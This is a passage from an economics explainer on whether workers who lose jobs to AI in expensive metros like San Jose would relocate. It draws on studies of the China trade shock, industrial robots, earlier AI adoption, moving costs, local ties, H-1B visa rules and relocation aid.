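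The same problem could arise in an expensive metro area. If total employment in San Jose recovers five or ten years after AI puts many programmers out of work, the new jobs may go to people who were in high school when the layoffs began.

### Some people did move

"Nobody moved" would be a poor summary of the China shock. The averages combine two groups that behaved in opposite ways:

| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure by 2019, per 100 working-age residents | Workers without a four-year degree | College graduates |
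|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from jobs in other zones | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| Departures to jobs in other zones | −0.8 | +0.5 |

College graduates in hard-hit zones became more likely to leave, while other workers became less likely to. Similarly, workers in the top third of earners left more often, and those in the bottom third left less often.

This is probably the best evidence in the study that displaced office workers would behave differently from factory workers. But the increase in graduates leaving was small, and the increase in graduates arriving was slightly larger. Most of the additional leavers had worked outside manufacturing, so most were not engineers who had lost factory jobs. They may have been teachers, accountants or managers who left a weak local economy for a better offer elsewhere.

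Young adults also responded. The population aged 18 to 24 fell by 1% to 2% per standard deviation of exposure in the first five or six years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. It had recovered by 2010 and then grew. The initial decline may reflect both young people leaving and others never coming, and either would fit the usual pattern in which people with few commitments react first.

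Researchers disagree about whether import competition reduced total local population. Greenland, Lopresti and McHenry (2019) reported that it changed local populations. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (2022), found that import competition did not reduce local populations overall between 1990 and 2015, although industrial robots did. They attribute the disagreement to their stricter controls for other differences between places.

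Clothing and furniture towns already differed from other towns before the imports came. If a town had been losing people since the 1970s, ignoring that trend would mean blaming imports for departures that would have happened anyway. Faber and colleagues controlled for each zone's population growth between 1970 and 1990, its region, the characteristics of its residents, its broad mix of industries and how routine its jobs were. These controls make that mistake less likely, but they can also remove part of a real effect, because a town's mix of industries is what exposed it to imports.

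The 2025 study's results depend on the same choice. Autor and colleagues found that the working-age population of hard-hit zones grew by about 5% more per standard deviation of exposure by 2019, but by only 3% more once they allowed for population growth between 1970 and 1990. The effect on total population is uncertain, since estimates range from a modest fall to a modest rise. None of these studies found that people left in the large numbers economists had once expected.

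Immigrants were the most willing to leave. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *Trading Places* that the foreign-born population of hard-hit zones fell by a larger proportion than the native-born population. This had little effect on the total population because few immigrants lived there. In 2000, foreign-born people made up 8.5% of the working-age population in a zone at the 75th percentile of import exposure, compared with 14.1% in a zone at the 25th percentile.

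The Great Recession produced a clearer response. Cadena and Kovak (2016) studied 2006 to 2010, when the housing market collapsed and construction workers lost their jobs. According to Autor and colleagues' summary of the paper, less-educated foreign-born men responded strongly to the loss of local work, some by returning to their home countries, but less-educated men born in the United States did not respond.

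The contrast may come from how long people had been in a place. The housing boom had drawn workers to growing cities only a few years earlier, whereas factories in most factory towns had done their hiring decades before, when fewer immigrants were coming to the country. San Jose and Seattle look more like the construction towns, because many of their programmers came recently, often from abroad, for a particular job. But programmers may not be able to count on their work resuming somewhere, as construction workers could in 2008.

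Autor and colleagues point to studies that found less-educated Americans moved in response to other shocks, such as mass layoffs and the rise and fall of coal mining. The lack of movement after the China shock was therefore not a fixed trait of American workers, or even of those without degrees.

### What a comparison of places cannot show

Each of these estimates compares zones that imports hit hard with zones they hit less, so none of them measures any effect that was the same everywhere.

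Suppose that without imports, 10% of workers in every zone would have moved over ten years. In the first case below, imports make everyone less likely to move. In the second, they make everyone more likely to move:

| | Hard-hit zones | Other zones | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports discourage moving | 8% | 9% | 1 point less moving |
| Imports encourage moving | 11% | 12% | 1 point less moving |

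Comparing the two groups gives the same answer in both cases. So the finding that departures fell means that workers in hard-hit zones left less often than workers in other zones, after allowing for differences between the places. It doesn't show whether the China shock made Americans as a whole more or less likely to move.

Estimates of total job losses face the same difficulty. In the 2013 study, Autor and colleagues calculated that cheaper Chinese production eliminated about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. They had to assume that imports reduced the national total and did not just change which zones had the factories. The assumption is reasonable because America bought much more from China than it sold there, but comparing zones can't confirm it.

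The problem will be worse for AI. Imports barely affected many places, so the less exposed zones were a fairly good guide to what would have happened without the shock. Almost no places will be so lightly affected by AI. If AI makes people everywhere afraid to give up a job or a lease, a study that compares Seattle with Tulsa could find almost no effect on migration even if the national effect were large.

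### San Jose and other educated places

Imports from China hurt some large cities as well as small factory towns. In the 2013 study, San Jose and Providence, Rhode Island, were the most exposed of the 40 largest commuting zones in both the 1990s and the 2000s. San Jose made a lot of computer hardware, which China was learning to make more cheaply. Washington, which now ranks near the top for AI exposure, was among the least exposed to imports.

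San Jose would therefore be the obvious place to look for a preview of what AI might do, but Autor and colleagues leave the San Jose zone out of their entire analysis because its growth in high-wage jobs outside manufacturing was so unusual. That makes sense for studying a typical hard-hit zone, since one large outlier can distort an average. However, the best evidence on who stayed and who left therefore excludes the hard-hit zone most like today's expensive hubs. The study also lacks records from Massachusetts and the District of Columbia, so it provides little evidence about Boston or about jobs in central Washington.

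Research on other educated places suggests that San Jose was an extreme case of a common pattern. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors studied how local economies replaced the factory jobs they lost to China. According to Faber and colleagues, a 2019 version of the study found that the shift into jobs outside manufacturing was particularly strong in areas with highly educated workers. Autor and colleagues report that the 2024 version found that about 40% of the shift between 1997 and 2007 took place within companies. A company might close a factory in one part of the country and expand its design, sales or management offices in another.

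Few of the factory workers changed both industry and region, so Autor and colleagues infer that companies mostly filled those new jobs with other people. So even when the same employer was growing elsewhere, a laid-off worker usually didn't move there.

Imports may even have drawn people to places with many service jobs. Faber and colleagues split commuting zones by how much each zone specialized in services before the shock. In service-heavy zones, import competition raised employment outside manufacturing, and more people moved in. In the other zones, employment and population fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance.

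Educated places coped well with the China shock because they could expand into other well-paid work, which attracted newcomers. If AI creates enough new work in San Jose, people may keep moving there too, but it is less clear whether displaced workers would get those jobs. After the China shock, San Jose's hardware assemblers may have stayed, as factory workers did elsewhere, or left as better-paid newcomers bid up rents. The 2025 study does not show which happened because it did not include them.

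## Why did industrial robots shrink local populations when imports did not?

In hard-hit areas, industrial robots eliminated jobs in offices and shops as well as in factories, while Chinese imports eliminated mainly factory jobs. Many of the people who would have taken the office jobs had been to college and could find work elsewhere, so fewer of them moved in. Robots did not cause more people to leave.

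### Two shocks in the same places

Faber and colleagues studied both robots and imports in 722 commuting zones, comparing changes over three periods: 1990 to 2000, 2000 to 2007 and 2007 to 2015. They found that imports did not reduce local populations overall. The robots weld, paint, assemble and pack, and carmakers use the most. American employers added about 1.5 robots for every 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2015.

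The economists measured exposure to robots in much the same way as exposure to imports, using robot growth in five European countries as the instrument. Robots were most common in the Midwest, while import competition was strongest in the Southeast and Northeast. The two shocks were almost unrelated across zones, with a correlation of 0.06, so the economists could estimate their effects separately.

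| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure, per decade | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −1.4% | −5.4% |
| Other jobs | −1.4% | +0.7%* |
| All jobs | −1.4% | −0.8%* |
| Working-age population | −0.6% | +0.5%* |
| Arrivals (2000–2015) | −1.8% | +1.7%* |
| Departures (2000–2015) | 0.0%* | +0.4%* |
| House prices (2000–2015) | −2.6% | +0.5%* |

An asterisk marks an estimate too imprecise to tell apart from zero.

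One standard deviation in robot exposure is 0.72 robots per 1,000 workers. The working-age population of the average zone grew by 9.3% per decade, and one standard deviation more exposure would have slowed that growth to about 8.7%. "Shrink" therefore means that a zone had fewer people than it would have had without the robots, though its population may still have grown.

The contrast between robots and imports is less certain than the table suggests. The margin of error on the population effect of imports is about 1.5 points in either direction, so imports could have reduced population as much as robots did. The robot estimate is more precise, but controlling for each zone's population growth before 1990 cut it almost in half, which suggests that places with many robots were already growing slowly. An earlier study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found only weak and inconsistent evidence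 that robots reduced population. Faber and colleagues attribute the difference to their own more complete population counts and more flexible controls.

### From factory jobs to office jobs

Imports destroyed a larger share of factory jobs than robots did, so factory losses can't explain why only robots reduced population. The difference came from jobs outside manufacturing. When Faber and colleagues divided local employment into 44 combinations of industry and skill, they found that robots eliminated the most jobs in routine manual factory work but also reduced employment in business services, professional services, retail and construction. Imports had mostly positive effects on employment outside manufacturing.

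Robots probably did wider damage partly because laid-off workers spent less, which hurt local shops and builders. Imports must have had this effect too, but they also made parts cheaper, and some companies responded by expanding their service work.

Robots reduced employment by about the same proportion, roughly 1.5%, among people with at least some college education and among people with none. The population response was very different:

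| Group | Fall in population for each 1% fall in the group's employment |
|---|---|
| At least some college | 0.60% |
| No college | 0.27% |
| Aged 31–50 | 0.57% |
| Aged 18–30 | 0.27% |

People who had been to college responded more than twice as strongly as others, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller. The college group includes people who dropped out after a year, so the figure is weak evidence about programmers. Young adults usually move the most, so the age results are surprising, as Faber and colleagues note.

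Losing office jobs as well as factory jobs could reduce population in two ways. The larger total loss could make a place less attractive to everyone, or the additional losses could fall on the people most willing to live elsewhere. Faber and colleagues think the second explanation fits better because the service-heavy zones that attracted newcomers during the China shock had no clear rise in total employment, which suggests that the kind of job mattered more than the number of jobs.

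### People stopped coming

Tax records show when a filer's address changes, so Faber and colleagues could count arrivals and departures separately from 2000 onward. Robots reduced arrivals and left total departures unchanged. Departures to places within 300 miles fell by 1.9%, perhaps because nearby factories were installing robots too. With fewer people arriving, house prices fell, which may have helped some residents to stay.

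These counts cover whole zones, so they can't show whether laid-off workers themselves became more likely to leave.

Faber and colleagues found that robots reduced arrivals most in zones whose neighbors had many residents with some college education. This would be expected if the drop came from educated people deciding not to move in. In these zones, a typical difference in robot exposure reduced arrivals by about 2.1%. Elsewhere the reduction was about 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero, although the job losses were similar.

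A small change in arrivals can have a large effect on local population because so many people move. Over ten years, the average zone took in newcomers equal to 41% of its population. Faber and colleagues calculate that each robot kept almost four working-age people from moving in, or about 730,000 people for the nearly 190,000 robots America added between 1993 and 2015. They warn against taking these numbers literally because the calculation ignores knock-on effects in the rest of the country. The true number per robot could also be anywhere from about zero to eight.

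Arrivals matter after other local shocks, not just after robots. In *Economic Shocks and Internal Migration* (2018), the economist Joan Monras found that migration responds to local shocks mostly through changes in how many people arrive. People leave every metro each year for ordinary reasons, and when fewer newcomers replace them, fewer people compete for the remaining jobs. Monras estimates that about 60% of the differences the Great Recession created between metros could fade within ten years.

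### Why robots hurt other local employers

Faber and colleagues built a model to work out why the two shocks affected other industries so differently. Each zone has factories, which sell to the whole country, and service firms, which sell to the factories. When factories hand some tasks to robots or to workers abroad, three things happen:

1. The workers who did those tasks lose their jobs.
2. Factory costs fall, so the factories sell more and need more workers and services.
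3. Factory production becomes cheaper relative to services, so the factories buy fewer services for each item they make.

Only the second and third effects reach the service firms. Leaving aside changes common to all zones, the model's equation for service jobs simplifies to

> % change in service jobs = (σ − ε) × % fall in factory costs

where σ is how strongly customers respond to lower prices and ε is how easily factories can replace services with their own production. Suppose costs fall by 5% and σ is 5, so sales rise by about 25%. If ε is 4, factories use about 20% less service work per item, and service jobs grow by about 5%. If ε is 6, they use about 30% less, and service jobs shrink by about 5%. Services gain when factories can't easily do without them.

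The saving on each task also matters. Drawing on other research, Faber and colleagues assume that employers save 40% on a task they move abroad and about 23% on a task they give to a robot. A bigger saving lets factories expand more, which replaces more of the jobs lost directly. In the model, this difference alone can explain why robots reduced population and imports did not, while differences in ε explain only part of the gap.

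This shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't test it. The model assumes that everyone has a job and is equally willing to move, so it leaves out the difference between educated and less educated workers suggested by the data. It also assumes that households buy no local services, so it leaves out the business restaurants lose when a laid-off welder stops eating out.

### What carries over to AI

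Faber and colleagues suggest that AI could affect places differently from trade, and even from robots, because it affects skilled workers, who respond more strongly to local job losses. Suppose an expensive metro has one million working-age adults who have been to college, and 750,000 of them have jobs. AI then eliminates 10% of those jobs, or 75,000. If this group responded as it did to robots, its population would end up 6% smaller than otherwise, and its employment rate would fall from 75% to about 72%. If the population did not change, the rate would fall to 67.5%, so migration would prevent more than half of the drop.

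AI also threatens professional jobs directly, whereas robots affected them only through the factories. The people who lose their jobs would then be the ones most likely to move, and the effect on population could be larger than it was in the Midwest.

However, the 60,000 people missing from this metro might all be people who never moved there, which is closer to what happened with robots. The displaced programmers would then still be in San Jose, though with fewer new graduates competing against them. The robot results are therefore better evidence that AI would reduce arrivals than that it would make displaced workers leave.

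The response could also be much weaker than 6% if AI reduces hiring in the other places graduates might choose. A graduate who avoided a Michigan car town in 2005 could go to Seattle or Austin, where there were few robots.

Savings from AI could have the opposite effect. An AI system that does a task for a tenth of a worker's cost saves 90%, far more than a robot does, and in the model larger savings help employers expand. But the model assumes that robots can't do service work, so those jobs remain for people when factories grow. AI can do many tasks in the professional services that would have to grow, so it may leave fewer jobs for people to move into.

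Migration did respond to robots, but not enough to offset the job losses. Jobs fell by 1.4% while the working-age population fell by only 0.6%, so a smaller share of working-age residents had work. Faber and colleagues describe the decline in employment and wages as long-lasting.

### What earlier AI did to local jobs

Two studies have looked for the local effects of AI itself, but both cover only the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They measure how much employers used AI rather than the share of tasks it could do.

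Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated AI adoption from the share of firms in each industry that used technologies such as machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving warehouse vehicles. Even in data processing and hosting, the leading industry, an average of only 6% of firms used each technology. Huang used adoption in Europe to predict adoption in America, much as the studies of imports and robots did.

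Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, instead measured AI by the growth of 19 technical occupations, including software developers and data scientists. This measure could include ordinary web development, but the results barely changed when they counted only data scientists.

| | Huang | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 722 commuting zones | 722 commuting zones |
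| Period | 2010–2021 | 2000–2020 |
| Effect of one standard deviation of adoption on the employment rate | −1.0 point | −1.0 point |
| Ages with the clearest losses | 16–25 and 46–65 | 25–44 |
| Effect on college graduates' employment | No clear effect | No clear effect overall |
| Effect on migration | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The studies' estimates of the total job loss are similar, but their findings on which age groups lost work conflict, so the details are less reliable than the overall estimate. Huang also found that wages fell by 2.3% for each standard deviation increase in robot adoption, and that job losses were mainly in factories and low-skill services, and among workers with a mid-level education. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that about 60% of the loss was in services, while employment grew in science and technology jobs and in the best-paid tenth of occupations.

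Neither study shows whether anyone moved. Bonfiglioli and colleagues report that people outside the labor force account for three-quarters of the fall in the employment rate and unemployed people for the rest. These shares count only people living in the zone, so they would add up to the whole fall even if thousands had left. Huang checked that employment had not fallen as a share of population merely because rich, AI-using places were attracting residents, but did not estimate whether AI changed the number of residents. The two papers' models also make opposite assumptions about migration. Workers in Huang's model can't change regions, while Bonfiglioli and colleagues assume that each zone has an unlimited supply of workers, as it would if people moved freely.

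The local losses don't necessarily mean that AI reduced employment nationally. Huang estimates that if one more firm in every thousand adopted AI, the national employment rate would change by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points. The change is positive if AI saves enough that higher incomes create more jobs than AI eliminates.

The gains in technical jobs are the result least likely to hold for generative AI, which can write code. Bonfiglioli and colleagues could treat a growing number of programmers as a sign that local employers were adopting AI, because those employers needed people to build and run it. An employer can now adopt AI to hire fewer programmers, so the same measure could show adoption falling in San Jose when it was accelerating.

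## What does moving cost, and who moves anyway?

Estimates of what it costs an American to move range from about $30,000 to $400,000. Most of that is the value people place on family, friends and a familiar neighborhood, with moving expenses only a small part. The cost varies widely, from people who would hardly move at any price to people who would move for nothing. Expensive metros have unusually many residents who grew up elsewhere, so after a similar shock they would probably lose more people than factory towns did.

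### How economists put a price on moving

Some effects of moving, such as leaving friends, have no price, so economists infer the cost of moving from the moves people don't make. When similar workers earn more in another state but few people move there, economists estimate the moving cost as the amount of money that would explain why so few go.

Kennan and Walker (2011), in *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions*, studied moves between states using a survey that interviewed the same young Americans year after year. To keep the workers comparable, they used 432 white men who had finished high school and never gone to college. About 2.9% of them moved to another state each year. In the model, a man knows what he earns where he lives but has to move to find out what he would earn elsewhere. Each year he compares staying with moving to every other state, based on wages,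 climate, distance, whether he has lived there before, and personal reasons that the researchers can't see.

The estimates of moving costs are high mainly because wages have so little effect on who moves, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Each year, 5.5% of men in the lowest-paying quarter of states moved, compared with 2.1% in the highest-paying quarter. The wage gap between the two groups of states was about $3,600 a year, which is worth roughly $62,000 over a 40-year working life at the paper's discount rate. To explain why so few men left the low-paying states despite that gap, the moving cost has to be about $304,000. If 30% of them had left each year, the same calculation would give about $51,000.

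The full model's estimate is similar, about $300,000 in 2007 dollars. *Labor Market Frictions and Moving Costs of the Employed and Unemployed* (Ransom 2022) found a cost of around $400,000 for men without a bachelor's degree, for the same reason.

No one actually pays these amounts. The $300,000 is the cost of a hypothetical move to an arbitrary state in an arbitrary year, as if a 24-year-old in Ohio had to go wherever a dart landed on a map. The cost falls steeply once people can choose:

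| Kind of move | Average cost in Kennan and Walker's model |
|---|---|
| To an arbitrary state | $300,500 |
| Forced, but to the state that suits the person best | about $39,000 |
| Moves the men actually made | −$78,200 |

A negative cost means that the move was a gain. The men who moved had reasons the researchers couldn't see, perhaps a girlfriend in Texas or a brother with a spare room, and in the model those reasons outweighed the cost. A layoff falls somewhere between a forced move and a freely chosen one. A laid-off worker is under pressure to do something soon, but still chooses where to go and can often wait.

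The large averages have another problem, which Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, worked out mathematically. In the standard model, if places A and B are equally attractive,

> Cost of moving from A to B = (1/μ) × ln(share of A's residents who stay ÷ share who move to B)

where μ is how strongly people respond to wages and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a researcher splits B into two halves. Only half as many people now move to each, so the estimated cost rises, although moving is no harder than before.

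Howard uses a deliberately silly example to show that estimates of the average moving cost depend on how a researcher defines a location. In the 2000 census, 43% of people had changed houses within five years. If every house counts as its own location, the average moving cost is at least 7.2/μ. If the only locations are "odd street numbers" and "even street numbers", it is about 1.3/μ. Estimates also rise when the researcher uses shorter time periods, and fall when the model includes more information about each person, such as birthplace. Howard therefore treats the average cost as a measure of how poorly a model predicts where people will live.

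This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the same models' predictions of how people respond to a local slump or a subsidy. But it would be a mistake to use $300,000 as C, the moving rule's term for everything a worker gives up by relocating. Both samples also lack college graduates. Ransom left them out because they search for distant jobs so differently from other workers.

### What people say they would give up

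For *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020) added questions to a nationwide New York Fed survey of household heads in 2018 and 2019. Each question offered a choice between staying put and moving to one of two other places. The places differed in household income and two other features, such as crime, distance or whether family lived nearby, and were otherwise identical. Respondents gave the percent chance that they would pick each option within the next two years, and most answered 16 such questions.

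The economists could then work out how much income each feature was worth to people. For example, someone equally likely to choose $70,000 far from family and $40,000 close to family would give up $30,000, or 43% of income, to be near them. The median respondent would give up about that much.

The method has a real advantage over records of actual moves. In real life, people who move usually leave their family behind at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two they mind. The survey varied them separately:

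| Group | Cost of moving itself, as a share of yearly income | Income they would give up to live near family |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | about 100% ($54,000) | 43% |
| "Mobile": open to moving if an opportunity came | 34% ($23,000) | 29% |
| "Rooted": didn't want to leave their community | 230% ($155,000) | 56% |

Just over half the respondents described themselves as rooted and just over a third as mobile. About one in eight called themselves "stuck", meaning they wanted to move but couldn't.

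Moving costs varied widely around these averages. The median was $31,000, but almost a quarter of people had a cost above $100,000. A fifth had a cost of zero or less, meaning they would be willing to move even if the new place were no better.

Another 12% of respondents gave a 100% chance of staying in every question, whatever the other places offered. Koşar and colleagues left them out of the main estimates because no finite cost could explain their answers. Some of them may have been clicking through, since they spent less time on the survey. The median also excludes respondents whose answers suggested they didn't prefer higher incomes, and they too were more likely to be rooted. The true median is therefore probably somewhat higher than $31,000.

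These answers predicted behavior, which survey answers don't always do. Moving costs were lower, by about 21% of income, for respondents who moved in the following months than for those who stayed.

The value of living near family could easily decide whether a laid-off analyst leaves San Francisco. The analyst in the earlier example had an expected wage of $90,000 there after the layoff, and moving to Columbus was worth $12,000 a year. At the median rate, living near family is worth about $39,000 a year to someone with that income. This far outweighs the gain from moving if the analyst's parents live in San Francisco, and makes the case for moving much stronger if they live in Columbus.

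### More people in expensive metros come from elsewhere

Most Americans live near where they grew up. By age 26, about 70% still live in the same commuting zone and 80% within 100 miles, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Who Moves Where—and Why*. But the share who stay nearby varies widely from place to place, and Zabek (2024) argues in *Local Ties in Spatial Equilibrium* that this affects how a place responds to economic trouble. Local ties here mean a preference for living where one was born.

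Zabek measured them by the share of adults aged 22 to 64 who lived in the state of their birth. The figures are for 2006 to 2008:

| Old industrial areas | Born in the state | Expensive metros | Born in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 81% | Boston | 55% |
| Buffalo | 78% | New York | 46% |
| Cleveland | 73% | San Francisco | 38% |
| Detroit | 72% | Seattle | 37% |
| Dayton | 70% | San Jose | 34% |
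| Providence | 57% | Washington | 18% |

State of birth is a crude measure of who is local. Someone born in Los Angeles counts as a local in San Jose, so San Jose probably has even fewer true locals than the table indicates. The measure undercounts locals in Washington, because the metro spreads over several states and a person who grew up in the Virginia suburbs counts as an outsider in the Maryland ones. It also counts immigrants as outsiders in every metro.

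The gap may also have narrowed since 2008. Coate and Mangum (2019), in *Fast Locations and Slowing Labor Mobility*, found that people had become more attached to the places that drew newcomers in the twentieth century. They estimate that this growing attachment explains most of the national decline in moving that population aging does not explain.

Local ties help to explain why the China shock caused so little migration. Zabek divided commuting zones into those where more than 60% of workers were born in the state and those where fewer were. The table gives the effect of an additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker:

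| | Many locals | Few locals |
|---|---|---|
| Population | no clear change | −0.8% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | −0.8 points | no clear change |
| Wages | −0.6% | no clear change |

In response to the China shock, the population fell in places where many residents came from elsewhere, much as Blanchard and Katz would have expected. It held steady in places where most residents were locals, but people there stopped looking for work or earned less. Imports also grew more in those places, by about $3,100 per worker in the 2000s, compared with $1,800 in the others. The China shock therefore mostly hit the kind of place that people are least likely to leave, whereas AI exposure is highest in places where many residents came from elsewhere.

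Places with few locals are also larger and have more educated residents, but Zabek found much the same pattern after controlling for age, education and housing costs. The results still conflict somewhat with those of Faber and colleagues, who used stricter statistical controls and found no overall effect of imports on population.

In Zabek's model, people respond most to a local downturn when they are close to undecided about living in a place. Almost everyone in Pittsburgh has a strong reason to be there, and few outsiders were thinking of moving in, so a downturn changes few people's decisions about where to live. San Jose depends on a steady flow of newcomers from Ohio, Texas and India who could have gone somewhere else. In a downturn, many of them would stop coming, and some recent arrivals would leave.

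### Education and the size of the job market

Educated workers are more likely than others to leave when an area loses jobs. *Demand Shifts, Population Adjustments, and Labor Market Outcomes during the 1980s* (Bound and Holzer, 2000) compared 132 metropolitan areas over a decade in which industrial metros in the Midwest lost many jobs. It used the national growth of each area's industries to predict how much the area's demand for labor would change. Workers left declining areas for growing ones, but those with little education were much less likely to move. Because they stayed, more of them competed for the remaining jobs, and their pay and employment fell further. Notowidigdo, in *The Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks*, also found that low-skill workers were less likely to move, and the robot study found a similar gap.

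Graduates also move more in ordinary times. Kennan and Walker report that 50% of college graduates in the youth survey moved between states from ages 18 to 27, compared with 24% of people who stopped at high school. Many of those moves were probably for college or a first job, so they are weak evidence of what a 45-year-old programmer would do after a layoff.

Whether graduates would stay this mobile as AI takes jobs depends on why they move. They might care less about home, or they might have more to gain by leaving. The survey by Koşar and colleagues suggests the second explanation, because mobile and rooted people had similar education and income. Graduates minded long distances less, but the cost of moving itself differed most clearly by age, marriage and home ownership.

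Graduates probably move more because employers in many cities compete for them. A laid-off accountant in Cleveland in 1985 could find accounting work in Atlanta, while a steelworker had fewer places to go. If AI reduces demand for accountants in both cities, a laid-off accountant would be in much the same position as that steelworker, and a degree would no longer be a good predictor of who leaves.

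### Age, partners, children and homes

Older people move less, but they are also more likely to be married, own a home and have lived in one place for years, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. Kennan and Walker's data separate age from one of the others, living away from home. Home here means the state where a man lived at age 14:

| Share who moved to another state each year | Living in home state | Living elsewhere |
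|---|---|---|
| Ages 20–25 | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Ages 26–34 | 1.2% | 8.8% |

The younger men moved a little under twice as often as the older ones. Men who lived away from home moved seven or eight times as often as those at home. Part of this gap must come from temperament, because men who have already moved once are more inclined to move. But many were also returning home. In the wider survey, half of the people who left a state by age 27 returned to their home state within the period. Among graduates, the share was 43%.

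A 25-year-old may be more likely to move than a 55-year-old because there are more years left to earn back the cost. Kennan and Walker found that this didn't fully explain why men were already moving less by their early thirties, when retirement was still far away. The cost of moving also seems to rise with age, perhaps because people form ties to the place where they live.

The evidence on marriage is mixed. Married people had higher moving costs in the survey by Koşar and colleagues, but marriage made almost no difference among the young men Kennan and Walker studied, once the researchers allowed for age. The partner's job may matter more than the marriage. Suppose the San Francisco analyst has a partner who earns $120,000 as a lawyer. In Columbus the partner would have an 80% chance of a job that pays $90,000, or $72,000 on average. The couple would gain $12,000 a year from the analyst's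 move but lose $48,000 from the partner's, so they would stay unless the partner also lost their job to AI.

Children seem to affect how far people are willing to move. Households with children placed a higher value on staying in their neighborhood and on good schools. After a layoff, moving to a cheaper house across town may be realistic for them even when taking a job in another state is not.

Homeowners had higher moving costs than renters. They were also older, and felt more rooted and more satisfied with where they lived. Once Koşar and colleagues accounted for those feelings, much of the difference in moving costs disappeared. A renter who has spent 20 years in the same part of Seattle may therefore be less willing to move than someone who bought an apartment there last year.

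### What happens after a layoff

People without a job move more than people with one. Ransom found this among men without degrees between 2004 and 2013. In that study, jobless men were about as likely to find work if they moved as if they stayed, but employed men were much less likely to have a job afterward if they moved. A layoff therefore removes one of the main reasons not to move, which is the risk of losing a job.

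In Ransom's model, unemployed men become more likely to leave when their own city has a downturn, but the effect is weaker when the downturn is national. This supports the earlier argument that workers would have less reason to leave if AI reduced hiring in every city at once.

Laid-off workers in Norway tended to move closer to their birthplaces, according to a study by Kristiina Huttunen, Jarle Møen and Kjell Salvanes that Zabek cites. Family can offer a spare room and help with children, and other research Zabek cites suggests that living near parents also brings some benefits at work. A programmer from Michigan who loses a job in San Jose might therefore move back to Michigan rather than to Austin, even if Austin has more openings.

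Moving may not undo the harm from a local downturn. In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession* (2019), the economist Danny Yagan used tax records to track Americans by where they lived in 2007, even if they later moved. For each additional percentage point that unemployment rose in their original area between 2007 and 2009, they were about 0.3 percentage points less likely to have a job in 2015, even though local unemployment rates had largely recovered by then. The harm was greater for older people and low earners, and moving away replaced little of the lost income.

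The places recovered better than the people who had lived there, as happened after the China shock. But Yagan's finding doesn't rule out that moving helped some people. Those who left may have been in worse trouble than those who stayed, and some of them might have done even worse without moving.

### Workers on H-1B visas

Some workers in expensive metros can't stay indefinitely while they look for another job. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign professionals, usually with degrees, and most approvals have long been for computer-related jobs. A federal rule that took effect in 2017 lets workers who lose such a job stay for up to 60 days, or until their authorized stay ends if that is sooner. If no new employer files a petition for them in that time, they have to qualify for another immigration status or leave the country.

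An American analyst in San Francisco can live on savings for a year while looking for local work, but an analyst on an H-1B visa with a week left under the rule will probably accept an offer in Tulsa, because they may otherwise have to leave the country. Visa holders should therefore be among the workers most willing to move within the United States if an employer will sponsor them. Many employers won't, so visa holders have fewer jobs to choose from than Americans with the same skills.

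If AI reduces hiring nationally, more workers on visas would have to leave the country, just as some less-educated immigrants left after the housing crash. San Jose would then lose people quickly, but counts of moves between states would not include those who went abroad. Their departure would also be weak evidence of whether other displaced programmers were willing to leave. In some families, one partner might be on a visa and have to leave the country while the other is an American citizen with a job in the city.

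### What relocation aid has achieved

If people stayed only because they couldn't afford to move, modest grants should have a large effect. Kennan and Walker simulated a payment of $10,000 for every move to another state, with no requirement to stay there for more than a year. The share of men who moved rose from 2.9% to about 4.9% a year, a large relative increase, but more than 95% still stayed. Because the government would also be paying the 2.9% who would have moved anyway, each additional move would cost about $24,500.

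Ransom simulated a similar grant for the unemployed, based on a bill introduced in Congress in 2015, and found that only about 3% to 5% would use it. The share was even lower among men already living in their home area. Both results come from models of men without degrees rather than from actual programs, so they may understate how many young professionals would accept the money.

Programs that help people move have a mixed record. Ransom cites a German study by Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt, who found that help with moving costs made unemployed people more mobile. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lost jobs to imports, paid most of the cost of moving to a new job in another area, but few workers used the allowance. The program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in 2022. It covered only job losses from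 trade, so a programmer replaced by AI software would not have qualified.

Workers had to find a job elsewhere before they could claim the allowance, and some may never have heard of it, so low use doesn't prove that the money was useless. But the survey results suggest a simpler explanation. The allowance paid for the truck but not for the other costs of moving, which averaged $54,000 in the survey. A grant can help someone who already wants to go, such as the one in eight who feel stuck, but it does much less for a worker whose parents, friends and children's school are all in the city where the worker lost the job.

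## Could displaced workers find better work somewhere else?

Workers who can easily move still need a reason to. If AI reduces demand for analysts everywhere, an analyst who leaves San Francisco for Rochester, New York, will pay less rent but may not find another job as an analyst. Moving leads to better work only if other occupations can use the analyst's skills and are easier to enter in Rochester. That seems unlikely for many well-paid office workers, because the jobs that best match their skills are mostly in the expensive metros they would be leaving.

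Factory workers who lost their jobs to imports could escape the local slump by moving, but they had to give up their trade. Imports shrank the furniture industry across the country, so a furniture maker from North Carolina had little hope of making furniture in Atlanta. But Atlanta also had jobs in warehouses, hospitals and construction, which imports hardly affected.

| | Furniture maker, 2005 | Analyst displaced by AI |
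|---|---|---|
| Same job elsewhere | Scarce, because the industry shrank nationwide | Scarce, if AI does the work everywhere |
| Other work elsewhere | Mostly unaffected by imports | AI can do part of nearly all office work |
| Local economy elsewhere | Often much healthier | Perhaps only a little healthier |

Because AI exposure is spread far more evenly than import competition was, the analyst has less of a local slump to escape.

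### Jobs that use the same skills

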